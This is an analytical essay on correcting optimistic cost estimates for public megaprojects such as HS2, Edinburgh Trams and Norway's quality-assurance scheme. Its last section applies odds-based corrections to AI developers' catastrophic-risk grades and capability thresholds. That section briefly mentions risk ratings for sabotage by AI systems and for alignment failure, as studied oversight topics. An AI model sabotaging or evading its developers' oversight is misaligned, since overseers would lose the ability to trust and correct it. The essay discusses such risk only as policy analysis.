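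HS2 may also have belonged in a more demanding class than ordinary railways. Its planners wanted trains that could run at 360km/h, faster than current European services, with an automatic driving system that nobody had used elsewhere. In May 2026 the department reduced the maximum speed to 320km/h and dropped the automatic system. HS2 Ltd expects this to save £1bn to £2.5bn, a small amount compared with an overrun of at least £26bn. The saving doesn't measure the full cost of the higher speed, however, because crews are still building the bridges, tunnels and embankments to the original specification.

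### HS2 Ltd's account of the causes

HS2 Ltd attributes the increase from £44.6bn to its £93.2bn target to four causes. The amounts below are calculated from its percentages, which the National Audit Office has not audited.

| Cause | Share of the increase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 34% | £16.5bn |
| Underestimated time and cost | 32% | £15.6bn |
| Inefficient delivery | 23% | £11.2bn |
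| Scope change | 11% | £5.3bn |

HS2 Ltd defines the last item, "scope change", as necessary works that planners had missed from the original scope, so the label is generous. If these works count as underestimation, poor estimating accounts for about two-thirds of the increase that inflation does not explain.

The remaining third is inefficient work. An uplift should cover an ordinary amount of inefficiency, since other railways in the reference class also had low productivity.

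Wild's team inherited most of these problems and has some interest in attributing them to its predecessors, but others describe a similar situation. Newswav's *HS2 cost increase is ‘terrible news’, says rail boss* quotes the rail minister, Lord Hendy, as saying that the figures HS2 Ltd gave him in July 2024 had "no substance". In March 2025 the company was on average 21 months behind in checking what its main contractors had spent, and the unchecked bills came to almost £5bn. This backlog made it hard to forecast the remaining cost accurately.

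HS2 Ltd's *HS2 funding* argues that the new estimate is different because it uses five years of data on the project's actual costs for tunnels, bridges and embankments. It also points out that Wild used the same experts and methods on Crossrail, where the last major re-estimate held. But Crossrail had completed most of its construction by then, while HS2 still has around half its spending to come and has yet to install and test the railway's systems, the stage that caused unexpected problems on Crossrail.

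The National Audit Office considers the new approach reasonable but the new figures highly uncertain. HS2 Ltd does not expect a firm baseline until spring 2027. A 2025 review by James Stewart, which the Department for Transport commissioned after HS2's earlier troubles, recommended publishing ranges instead of single figures, and the department has done so. The department's summary of the case for continuing, *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026), does not state the probability that the cost will stay within the range, so readers cannot tell whether £102.7bn is a P80, a P95 or neither.

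### When the correction comes too late

The department's value-for-money figures show why an estimate needs correcting before construction starts. In 2020 it expected Phase 1 to return £1.20 of benefits for every £1 of cost. If it had known the present costs then, the figure would have been 30p to 40p, which it classes as poor value. Yet in 2026 it estimated that completing the line would return £1.50 to £6.40 for every £1, more than it expected in 2020.

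Under Treasury rules, the calculation ignores money already spent and compares finishing the railway with cancelling it. HS2 Ltd estimates that cancellation, including making the sites safe, would cost £33bn to £58bn, and that completion would cost £46.8bn to £61.7bn. The department subtracts the cancellation cost from the completion cost.

Suppose completion costs £55bn, cancellation costs £40bn and the benefits are worth £24bn. The net cost of carrying on is £15bn, so each £1 returns £1.60 of benefits. A 10% uplift to the cancellation estimate raises it to £44bn, which reduces the net cost to £11bn and increases the return to almost £2.20.

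The department also applied an optimism-bias uplift to its estimate of the cancellation cost, which is consistent because demolition and land restoration can overrun like any other work. But this uplift strengthens the case for the railway by raising the estimated cost of cancelling it, whereas uplifts are usually meant to restrain a sponsor who wants to build. The department told the National Audit Office that ministers relied on advice that the return exceeded £1.50, not on the full range.

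The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026), the notice of a parliamentary hearing held in September, cites the committee's 2024 finding that HS2 had become very poor value for money. The committee asked whether Phase 1's benefits justified its total cost, while the department asked whether to keep spending, so both can be right. In 2020, when most of the money was unspent, the two questions would have had much the same answer, and a larger uplift could still have changed the decision.

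### Two failures as evidence

Edinburgh Trams and HS2 are well known because they went wrong, so they are a poor sample for judging uplifts in general. Some projects would overrun even if every P80 budget were perfectly calibrated. If 20 unrelated projects each had an 80% chance of staying within budget, four would overrun on average, and the chance of at least two overruns would be 93%.

Neither project tested a P80 budget. Edinburgh's promoter had removed the uplift before the council approved the final business case, and HS2's approved funding was closer to the level that would cover a railway's average overrun than to the P80 level. The overruns are therefore much better evidence of how sponsors treat uplifts than of whether the percentages would be right for sponsors who kept them. The Edinburgh documents are detailed enough to follow that treatment step by step.

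Successful uplifts are also easy to miss. If tie had used a 66% uplift in 2005, the council might have rejected the tram or approved a smaller one, and the record would show no overrun. A fair test of uplifts would have to count such projects too. The tram's later extension to Newhaven could be another case, since the council's papers for it include Oxford Global Project Ltd's *Reference class forecasting*, a forecast made by the method that tie had passed over in 2005.

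## Norway's external quality assurance of state projects

Since 2000, Norway has required outside consultants to review the cost estimates of most large state projects before parliament votes on the money. In Edinburgh, by contrast, the company building the tramway calculated its own risk allowance and later cut it to fit the budget. Almost three-quarters of the finished projects reviewed in Norway have stayed within the limit that parliament set, but costs often grew a great deal before parliament set it.

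### Two reviews, five years apart in origin

The scheme followed a series of scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group reported in 1999 that 8 of 11 projects had overrun (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015, *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*). The Finance Ministry then introduced KS2, an external review of a project's cost estimate and management plan. KS stands for *kvalitetssikring*, or quality assurance, and English documents use QA. In 2005 the ministry added an earlier review, KS1, which covers the choice of concept.

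Suppose a ministry wants to speed up travel across a fjord. Before KS1, it has to compare doing nothing with at least two kinds of solution, such as a bridge and more frequent ferries. It estimates the benefits of each and gives a P50 and a P85 for the investment cost. In KS1, consultants review this work, and the cabinet then chooses a concept or drops the idea. If the cabinet chooses the bridge, the roads agency plans it in more detail. KS2 comes at the end of that planning, just before the vote in parliament.

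The Norwegian Ministry of Finance sets out the current rules in *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025). They apply to projects with an estimated total budget above NOK 1bn (roughly £75m), or NOK 300m for digitalisation projects. The threshold was originally NOK 500m and rose to NOK 750m in 2011. The ministry last revised the rules in November 2025 but did not change the thresholds, and the Norwegian government's *State project model* page gave the same figures in July 2026.

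The rules do not cover the state's direct oil investments, the regional health authorities or the national grid company. The state's road company, Nye Veier, and its railway company, Bane NOR, must go through KS1 but arrange their own checks in place of KS2.

### From the agency's estimate to parliament's limit

A KS2 review begins when the responsible ministry decides that the agency's plans are ready. The agency hands over a management plan, a base estimate, its own uncertainty analysis and a comparison of at least two ways of contracting the work. The Finance Ministry and the responsible ministry jointly commission the review from a consortium of consultants. Seven consortia hold framework agreements, according to the Concept Research Programme's *Statens prosjektmodell*. (The programme, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, studies projects under the scheme.) A firm that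 has already worked on a project cannot review it.

The consultants check the agency's base estimate and then make their own uncertainty analysis, which gives a probability distribution for the final cost. From this they recommend a cost limit for the agency, normally the P50, and one for parliament, normally the P85 minus the value of a list of possible cuts. They also advise on how to run the project within these limits. The government and parliament can choose other figures.

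According to *In search of success* (Welde, 2025), the average KS2 review takes 195 days and costs €230,000, and the average KS1 review takes 290 days and costs €270,000. Reviews cost less than 0.2% of project costs.

An agency that expects to exceed its own limit needs its ministry's consent to use the reserve between the two limits. NASA headquarters similarly holds back part of a project's funding. For roads, railways and defence, the ministry usually has to find the money within an existing appropriation, so releasing it to one project can delay another. For projects that need a special appropriation, the government must state in its funding proposal who may release the reserve.

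The list of cuts gives managers a way to save money if a project might exceed parliament's limit. The agency ranks possible simplifications in the order it would make them, with the cost and timing of each. If a road has a P50 of NOK 2.5bn and a P85 of NOK 3.0bn, and a simpler junction would save NOK 100m, parliament's limit would be the P85 minus that saving, or NOK 2.9bn. The reserve would be the NOK 400m between the P50 and the limit. The manager has to choose the simpler junction before the builders reach it. After that, the saving is lost but the limit is still NOK 100m lower because of it.

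### The new Government Quarter

Norway is rebuilding its government offices in central Oslo, which a terrorist attack damaged in 2011. Consultants completed the KS2 review of the first stage in July 2020, and the funding decision followed that year. They reviewed the cost and its uncertainty twice more during construction. *Byggetrinn 1 Nytt regjeringskvartal* (Rosseland, Berntsen and colleagues, 2024) compares the consultants' results with those of Statsbygg, the state's building agency. All amounts are in billions of kroner at January 2024 prices.

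| | Consultants, winter 2022–23 | Statsbygg, 2024 | Consultants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | 20.0 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| Expected additions | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Expected cost | 22.3 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Further reserve up to P85 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| P85 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 23.1 |

In 2024 Statsbygg and the consultants agreed on the expected cost but not on the risk. The consultants started from a lower base estimate and added more for uncertainty, which put their P85 NOK 0.3bn above Statsbygg's. The consultants' reserve had more than halved since the previous review, mainly because less work remained, few contracts were left to award, and Statsbygg had reorganised the project.

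Statsbygg's limit was NOK 22.1bn and parliament's was NOK 24.1bn, which left NOK 2.0bn in reserve. Statsbygg wanted to use some of the reserve to raise its own limit, because the ministry had approved changes to the building that had added NOK 186m to the base estimate since summer 2023. It did not control the reserve, so it needed agreement from outside the project. The consultants advised against raising the limit because the expected cost was still within it, but they urged the ministry to make sure it could release money quickly if needed.

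If the consultants' distribution was roughly bell-shaped, parliament's limit had about a 98% chance of holding in 2024. That probability is little help in judging the original approval, because the limits had changed in 2023 and the project had shrunk since 2020. A final cost below NOK 24.1bn would therefore be a success only against a revised baseline.

### How often the limits have held

If estimates are accurate, about 50% of projects should finish within the agency's cost limit and somewhat under 85% within parliament's. Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, reports that 42% of 111 finished projects met the agency's limit and 73% met parliament's. Their final costs averaged 5% below parliament's limit. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reports that the final costs of a set of 94 projects averaged 4.4% above the agency's limit.

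Chance could explain the 42%. If every P50 were accurate and the projects were unrelated, a share that low would occur about 6% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 73%. Parliament's limit is the P85 minus the value of the possible cuts. Accurate P85 limits would produce so many overruns in fewer than one in 500 such samples, but if the deduction typically lowered the limit to a P80, that many would occur about 5% of the time. The limits therefore seem somewhat too low, though it is impossible to say by how much without knowing the size of the deductions.

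Performance also seems to be getting worse. Of the first 40 projects to finish, 80% stayed within parliament's limit, and Volden describes the trend since then as negative. These figures exclude some of the worst cases, which were still under construction in early 2025. Welde lists cost increases of 84% on a life sciences building and 41% on the Viking Age Museum.

Projects have kept to their budgets better than to their schedules. About half of the 111 projects finished late. The average delay across all of them was ten months, but the median was only two months, and defence projects raised the average. Only about a third met both their cost and schedule targets, according to *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024).

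### Roads before and after 2000

To find out whether the reviews had an effect, Odeck and colleagues compared 18 road projects estimated before 2000 with 22 estimated later. All were big enough to need a KS2 review under the original threshold.

| | Before 2000 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects over the approved estimate | 72% | 27% |
| Mean deviation from it | +13% | −11% |
| Standard deviation | 22 points | 17 points |

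Part of this improvement may come from larger reserves. The paper treats the approved estimate as a P85 in both periods, but the two-limit budget did not exist before 2000. If the earlier estimates contained smaller allowances, costs could have looked better afterwards even if forecasting had not improved. The authors conclude that the scheme reduced overruns without making the agency's estimates more accurate, because the average error fell only from 13% to 11%. That conclusion is a little harsh, since the scatter also fell.

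Smaller roads provide a comparison group. On projects below NOK 50m, which never needed a review, the average overrun was 11% in both periods. On those between NOK 50m and NOK 100m, it stayed at about 7%. Above NOK 100m it fell from 9% to −4%, though more than half of the later projects in this group were too small for KS2. Odeck and colleagues suggest that the agency applied the lessons of the reviews to these projects too. Something other than the reviews may instead have improved the estimates for large roads. Klakegg notes that the roads agency began using probability-based estimates in the mid-1990s, several years before the first KS2 review.

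Final costs averaged 3% below the consultants' P85 estimates and 11% below the agency's. The paper concludes that the consultants were more accurate, and takes the agency's larger gap as a sign that it inflates its figures to avoid overruns. But 85% of projects should finish below an accurate P85. With a standard deviation of 17 points, the average final cost would then be about 18% below the P85. By that standard both margins were too small, especially the consultants'. If the consultants' errors had the same spread, about four in ten projects would have exceeded their estimate.

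### Growth before KS2

The main objection to Norway's good record is that cost growth is measured only from the point when parliament sets a project's cost limit. By then, the estimated cost may already be far higher than when ministers first took an interest. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, by Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, brings together the Norwegian studies of this early growth and adds a new one.

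| Study | Projects | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welde and others, 2014 | 12 | First estimate, often informal, to approval | 70% to 1,300% |
| Welde, 2014 | 15 roads | First mention in parliament to final cost | 53% on average |
| Ulstein and others, 2015 | 4 buildings | KS1 to KS2 | 30% to 138% |
| Jordal, 2019 | 27 | KS1 to KS2 | 43% on average |
| Farid, 2024 | 12 | KS1 to KS2 | −3% on average |
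| Welde and colleagues, 2025 | 20 | Early cost target to end of planning | 3% on average |

In the 2014 road study, final costs averaged 1% above the agency's limit. A road that ministers first presented to parliament at NOK 1bn could therefore cost about NOK 1.5bn and still count as almost on budget.

One of the Norwegian scheme's two defences against this is the chance to stop a project at KS1. By Welde's count, 57 of 128 projects that went through KS1 continued to detailed planning, while the government rejected the other 71 or put them on hold. KS2 comes much later, when an agency has spent years on one solution and local politicians expect to get it. But KS1 did not make the early estimates reliable. Jordal's 27 projects had all passed it, and their estimated costs still rose by 43% before KS2. If the costs of the alternatives would have risen less, the cabinet may have chosen the wrong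 concept.

The other defence is a cost target for the planning phase, which the Finance Ministry introduced in 2017. The government or the agency sets the target, normally at P50, and planners have to record every change that affects the cost. This seems to have worked, since estimates at the end of planning were on average only 3% above the target. But for the 14 projects with an earlier estimate on record, the target was already 29% above that estimate, so much of the growth came before the target was set. The agencies also helped choose which projects the researchers studied, and may have put forward the ones that went well.

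Planners can also meet a cost target by building less. Several of the projects in Farid's study had reduced their scope, which makes the 3% fall in cost less impressive. An interviewee told Welde and colleagues about a project that stayed within its target by postponing its last building stage, which would have contributed most to the project's purpose.

The changes of November 2025 address cost growth before the target is set. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Oppdatert rundskriv 108 Statens prosjektmodell* (2025), the letter announcing them, extends the formal cost target to building projects. It also requires their planners to record changes as soon as the cabinet has chosen a concept. The ministry hopes the records will show which errors recur in the first estimates. It has not required planners to raise their estimates by a percentage based on past cost growth, although the Norwegian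 studies could supply one.

### Consultants with a repeat client

The firms that carry out the reviews have reasons to please the state. The Finance Ministry has put the framework agreements out to tender every few years, most recently in 2023, and a firm that isn't chosen again loses this work. Many of these firms presumably also want contracts from the agencies whose estimates they review.

The arrangement protects the consultants in some ways. The Finance Ministry, which has to fund the project, is one of their clients, and it gains nothing from a low estimate that later proves wrong. The reports are generally public, so a consultant who approves a weak estimate risks embarrassment when the final cost is known. However, the ministry that wants the project is the other client, and it decides when the plans are ready for review.

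None of the Norwegian studies tests whether commercial ties affect the consultants' figures. Their estimates for roads were lower than the agency's, but this could reflect either honest analysis or a wish to please. A better test would compare each firm's record on projects for ministries that also give it other work with its record on its other projects.

The Finance Ministry, which is in charge of the Norwegian reviews, also pays the researchers who produced almost everything known about how well they work. It funds the Concept programme, according to NTNU's *Concept Research Programme* page, and Welde, Volden and Klakegg all belong to the programme. These researchers have still reported findings unfavourable to the scheme, including much of the evidence on early cost growth and worsening results.

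## What the schemes share and how a correction can fail

The American, British and Norwegian schemes all start from something the sponsor supplies, whether an estimate, a description of the programme or a list of risks. They differ in who corrects it and how much force the correction has.

| Scheme | Who makes the correction | Data | Does it bind? | Who controls the reserve | Do outcomes feed back? | Best evidence of effect |
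|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (CAPE) | An independent office makes or approves an estimate | Costs of earlier weapons | No, officials must only consider it | The services, whose managers work to a lower target | Yes, through contractors' cost reports | Median cost growth of 3%, against 27% before 2009, but on younger programmes |
| NASA | The project team, with outside review | The project's own schedule, costs and risks | Normally, but officials can accept less than 70% | Headquarters | Not automatically | Average growth of 4.5% from the commitment, but no improvement from the design estimate |
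| GAO | The agency, after an audit | The agency's documents and model | No | The agency | No, nobody has compared scores with outturns | None on overruns |
| Green Book | The department | Its own past errors, or 50 older projects | An adjustment does, the published percentages don't | The department | They should, but the generic table is unchanged | No direct test |
| UK transport uplifts | The sponsor, from published figures | Overruns on finished transport projects | Only partly, and only in the economic case | The uplift does not set the reserve | Yes, in the 2020 update | Average growth of 7% on rail projects |
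| Norway (KS2) | Outside consultants | The agency's estimate and a new risk analysis | No, but parliament's limit does | The ministry | Researchers track them, but no percentage follows | Large roads over their estimate fell from 72% to 27% |

The 7% comes from a Department for Transport note on rail, which compares final costs with estimates that already included uplifts and contingency. Other evidence on reference class forecasting is mixed. Park's study of 107 projects, as summarised in a review of 61 papers on the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), found that British estimates made with reference classes were more accurate than American ones made by Monte Carlo simulation, though the two countries differ in many other ways. In *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019), Themsen followed a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives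 even though its planners had used the method.

None of the evidence in the table comes from a controlled trial. It compares different periods or different sets of projects, so other explanations are possible. A correction can also go wrong in three general ways, which apply to all the schemes to some degree.

### Choosing the project that looks cheapest

Suppose two railways would each cost exactly £100m. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £20m. A ministry builds whichever looks cheaper. The lower estimate averages 100 − 20/√π, or about £89m, so the chosen railway costs about £11m more than its estimate on average. This happens even when the estimators are honest and have no optimism bias, because the ministry tends to pick a project whose cost was underestimated.

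The effect grows with competition. If the ministry chose among ten such railways, the lowest estimate would average about £69m. An uplift of 13% would bring the average winning estimate back to £100m with two candidates, but with ten the uplift would have to be 44%. An uplift calculated when few projects competed for money will therefore be too small when many do.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that honest errors can produce a persistent bias even if they scatter around zero. Flyvbjerg had argued that such a bias must have another cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan, and treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors with no overall bias and selected the 100 proposals with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs.

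When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran by about 15% on average, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. In another simulation, where the standard deviation was 40% and only one proposal in ten was selected, costs overran by almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the size researchers observe.

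The simulation shows only that selection could be the cause. Nobody knows how large the errors are across all proposals, because rejected proposals never have a final cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception and say they cannot refute Flyvbjerg's conclusion, but they reject his argument for it.

One objection is that selection can bias the results only if estimates influence which projects are chosen, and some studies have found that benefit-cost ratios have little effect on that choice. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost almost always matters when money is short. Officials also drop many ideas because of rough early figures, long before anyone publishes an appraisal.

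Swedish records partly support them. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and its being ready to build. The average rise from the government's go-ahead to completion was only 4%. Swedish governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the plan, so projects are effectively chosen at the start, when estimates are roughest. Sweden's transport agency has little reason to understate costs, since its total budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects, but the towns and companies that want a project do have a reason to understate its cost.

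But costs rose by 20% or less before construction in half the Swedish projects, and the most common change was close to zero. Selection among symmetric errors would have pushed up the whole distribution. Instead, a minority of projects with very large increases raised the average, so a long upper tail in the costs themselves must also have contributed.

An uplift based on finished projects also offsets the average effect of selection, provided that officials choose new projects in much the same way. It does not help them choose between similar projects. A stricter pass mark raises the average quality of what gets built, but Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that it also increases the average error among the selected projects, because a project then needs a more favourable estimate to pass.

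A uniform uplift can also cause good projects to fail a fixed test. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank, in which reference class forecasts would have screened out some loss-making dams but also some that were worth building. Eliasson's remedy is to plan more projects than the government can afford and cancel those whose costs rise. This addresses the problem directly, but governments find it hard to cancel projects, and planning projects that are never built costs money.

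### Sponsors who know the multiplier

Suppose an honest base estimate for a railway is £100m, similar railways have cost 50% more than their estimates, and a reviewer therefore multiplies every estimate by 1.5. A sponsor who wants ministers to see £100m can report £67m. If the reviewer later notices that railways reported at £67m cost £150m and raises the factor to 2.25, the sponsor can report £44m the next time, and the arithmetic allows this to continue indefinitely.

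A fixed factor keeps working if sponsors gain nothing from a low estimate or cannot change it, for instance because it comes from signed contracts. It can also work despite some manipulation if all sponsors keep understating costs by the same proportion. The next table shows three sponsors of identical railways, each with an honest estimate of £100m and a final cost of £150m.

| Sponsor's behaviour | Reported estimate | Multiplied by 1.5 | Multiplied by 1.875 |
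|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | £100m | £150m | £188m |
| Cuts the estimate by a fifth | £80m | £120m | £150m |
| Cuts the estimate by a third | £67m | £100m | £125m |

If every sponsor cut its estimate by a fifth, the reviewer could learn to apply a factor of 1.875 and get the right answer. When all three kinds of sponsor are present, no single factor corrects every estimate, and any factor makes the honest sponsor's railway look the most expensive.

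This matches a general result in economics. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who relies on a figure that interested parties can distort. In simple cases, the decision-maker can work backwards from the distorted figure to the truth. But if people differ in how well or how willingly they manipulate, the decision-maker can't tell whether a low figure comes from a cheap project or from a sponsor who distorted it more.

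Frankel and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the figure less weight than the data seem to justify, because that reduces the reward for manipulating it. In one of their examples, a bank or search engine that kept adjusting its rule to the latest data would settle on a weight of 0.7, but would make more accurate decisions at 0.6. Their model is deliberately simple and does not deal with construction, but it reveals a weakness in multipliers. With a factor of 1.5, every £1 the sponsor removes from the estimate lowers the corrected cost by £1.50. If a reviewer instead averaged the sponsor's figure with an outside one, such as the usual cost per mile, each £1 removed would lower the result by only 50p.

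Sponsors have the information they would need to lower their first estimates in expectation of an uplift, because the Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook gives them the full curves behind its uplifts. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues cite several authors who argue that sponsors will do this, but no study that measured it. The rail P50 fell between 2004 and 2020, although widespread lowering of estimates should have raised it. That is weak reassurance, because nearly all the railways in the data were outside Britain and most of their sponsors had no British uplift to anticipate.

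Edinburgh's promoter didn't need to understate the base estimate, because it could argue the uplift down. If a government made the uplift percentage non-negotiable, the obvious way to make a project look cheaper would be to understate the base estimate.

A shaded project eventually joins the reference class and raises the next uplift, but this correction is slow. A railway may take 15 years to produce a final cost, and sponsors can change their behaviour much sooner. Where sponsors have a strong motive to shade and differ in how far they will go, a reviewer has to audit the inputs as well as applying the uplift. A sponsor reporting £67m for a £100m railway must have left something out or assumed unusually low prices, and someone who checks quantities and unit costs may find it. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues recommend that the team making the first estimate should not also apply the correction.

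### Reserves that get spent

An accurate correction can still raise costs if managers treat the extra money as theirs to spend. Kujawski, an engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calls this principle "Money Allocated is Money Spent" (2007). Savings on one part of a project are then rarely available to cover overruns on another.

In a hypothetical project, two parts are each equally likely to cost £80m or £120m, and each part's manager has a budget of £100m. If the managers return what they save, the project costs £200m on average. If they spend their whole budgets, each part costs either £100m or £120m, and the project costs £220m on average. Raising each budget to £120m would prevent overruns, but if the managers still spent everything, the project would always cost £240m.

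Spending the reserve also distorts the data used for the next correction. If a project with a base estimate of £100m could have cost £120m but spends its whole £140m budget, the record will show a 40% overrun, which will seem to confirm that a 40% uplift was right.

How often this happens is uncertain. Bitten and Hunt assume, without measuring it, that a project manager with extra funds will find a use for them, such as another test. Eliasson, drawing on interviews with Swedish planners and project managers, reports that they often design up to the first estimate and have little reason to look for savings below it. He also mentions an Italian study in which public authorities tended to overestimate the money they needed, yet large overruns still occurred during construction. He suggests this may be because generous contingencies gave contractors room to ask for more.

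Many projects in Norway and at NASA have finished below their limits, so managers do not always spend their reserves. But in both schemes someone above the project controls part of the money, so projects may have underspent because of this safeguard, not because managers felt little temptation to spend the reserve. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues found no good test of how added money changes a project's behaviour, and suggest starting with classroom experiments.

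The usual solution is to hold the reserve above the project level. In the example, headquarters could give each manager £80m and release another £40m only to a part that proved expensive, which would bring the average back to £200m. GAO's *Allocating, Phasing, and Converting a Risk Adjusted Cost Estimate* likewise tells management to keep contingency until a specific need arises, even if the estimate has already divided it among the parts. In Bitten and Hunt's simulation of a mixed set of missions budgeted at 70% confidence, most performance measures were best when managers received only enough for 40% or 50% confidence.

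The arrangement depends on headquarters being able to tell whether a request for extra money reflects a real need. Flyvbjerg points out that a project's managers will always know more about it than outsiders. A manager who expects headquarters to pay can also let a problem grow until it qualifies for extra money. Norway's rule that extra money may have to come from other projects helps, because officials who would lose funds have a reason to question the request.

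### When a fixed correction can work

A fixed percentage correction has to be based on many comparable finished cases. If overruns have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average of ten projects is uncertain by almost 30 points either way, and the average of 100 by about eight.

A correction needs a measured outcome, and the error must be calculated from estimates made at the same project stage as the ones officials will correct. Construction costs usually meet these requirements, but benefits often don't.

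Reporting behaviour must be stable. Sponsors must keep producing estimates roughly as they did when the record was compiled, and officials must keep choosing among them about as strictly. The correction itself can break this condition once sponsors know about it.

Finally, an uplift works well only if the error is mostly bias. Swedish projects overran their go-ahead estimates by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Correcting for the average would reduce the typical error (root mean square) only from 22.4 points to 22. If the projects had overrun by 40% on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same correction would have cut it from 41 points to 10. For the actual Swedish projects, a shared reserve would be far more useful than an uplift.

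## The arithmetic of correcting an AI risk estimate

An uplift adjusts a numerical estimate, but AI developers rarely give one for the risk of catastrophe. As of late 2026, the leading companies mostly describe the overall risk in words or say whether a model has reached a defined level of capability.

### Grades, thresholds and test scores

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, grades its risks in words. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its AI systems, and the risk of their helping people make known types of chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low", the latter with substantial uncertainty. The company considered both how much its models add to the risk from other developers' systems and how high the risk would be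 if every developer had similar models and practices. It gave no probability for either.

These grades change in small steps. Anthropic (2025) called the sabotage risk from an earlier model "very low, but not completely negligible". In June 2026 the company corrected the summary of a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). It raised the grade to "low" in August and kept it there in a September system card.

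The August change was a correction for uncertainty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old grade, but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it multiplied its estimate by two or by a hundred. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, notes that the grades have no strict definition. It also quotes Anthropic as saying it has no consensus on a specific likelihood of catastrophe from automated research.

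OpenAI reports whether its models reach capability thresholds. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the definition OpenAI published before the release, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The definition covers what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic, which also gives grades, judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

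Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on critical capability levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 adds lower "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. In a November 2025 report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind said that estimates of harm are highly uncertain for lack of data, but worth attempting because they help it decide which scenarios to prioritise. A standard correction would help little with prioritising, because it would leave the scenarios in the same order, just as a uniform uplift leaves road projects in the same order.

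A percentage uplift can't correct a grade until someone attaches a number to it, but it can be applied to the test scores on which a threshold judgement partly rests. In one trial that Anthropic describes in its February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threshold for stricter protection was a ratio of 2.8, which an uplift of 11% would have reached. The ratio for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70, which would have needed an uplift of 65%. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter protection anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need.

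### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a developer claims that the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Adding 50%, a fairly large uplift for a railway, would raise it to 1.5 in 10,000. With a billion lives at stake, that adds 50,000 expected deaths. But a claim about an event that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and a 50% uplift would leave most of that error in place. Larger multipliers don't work for high estimates, since multiplying 20% by ten gives 200%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

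Correcting the odds avoids both problems. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4. The reviewer multiplies the odds by a factor *k* and converts the result back into a probability. For a claimed probability *p*:

Corrected probability = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

With a factor of 10, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and the probability is 10/14, or about 71%.

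| Claimed probability | Claimed odds | Odds after a factor of 10 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 10 to 4 | 71% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Multiplying the odds by ten is almost the same as multiplying the probability by ten when the risk is small, and for large risks the result approaches 100% without passing it. The same method can also correct a judgement about a threshold. If a developer is 95% sure that a model is below a dangerous level of capability, a factor of 10 raises the chance that the developer is wrong from 5% to 34%.

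Correcting every estimate by a single factor assumes that developers understate the odds by the same proportion at every level of risk, which may be wrong. A company could be fairly reliable about 20% risks, which resemble things it has seen happen, but very poor at telling a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk. Multiplying by a factor also leaves an estimate of zero unchanged.

If a regulator applied a correction factor of 10 and allowed a corrected risk of up to 1 in 1,000, developers could claim a risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000. A developer that knew the factor could aim for that figure, just as a railway's sponsor can lower its base cost estimate.

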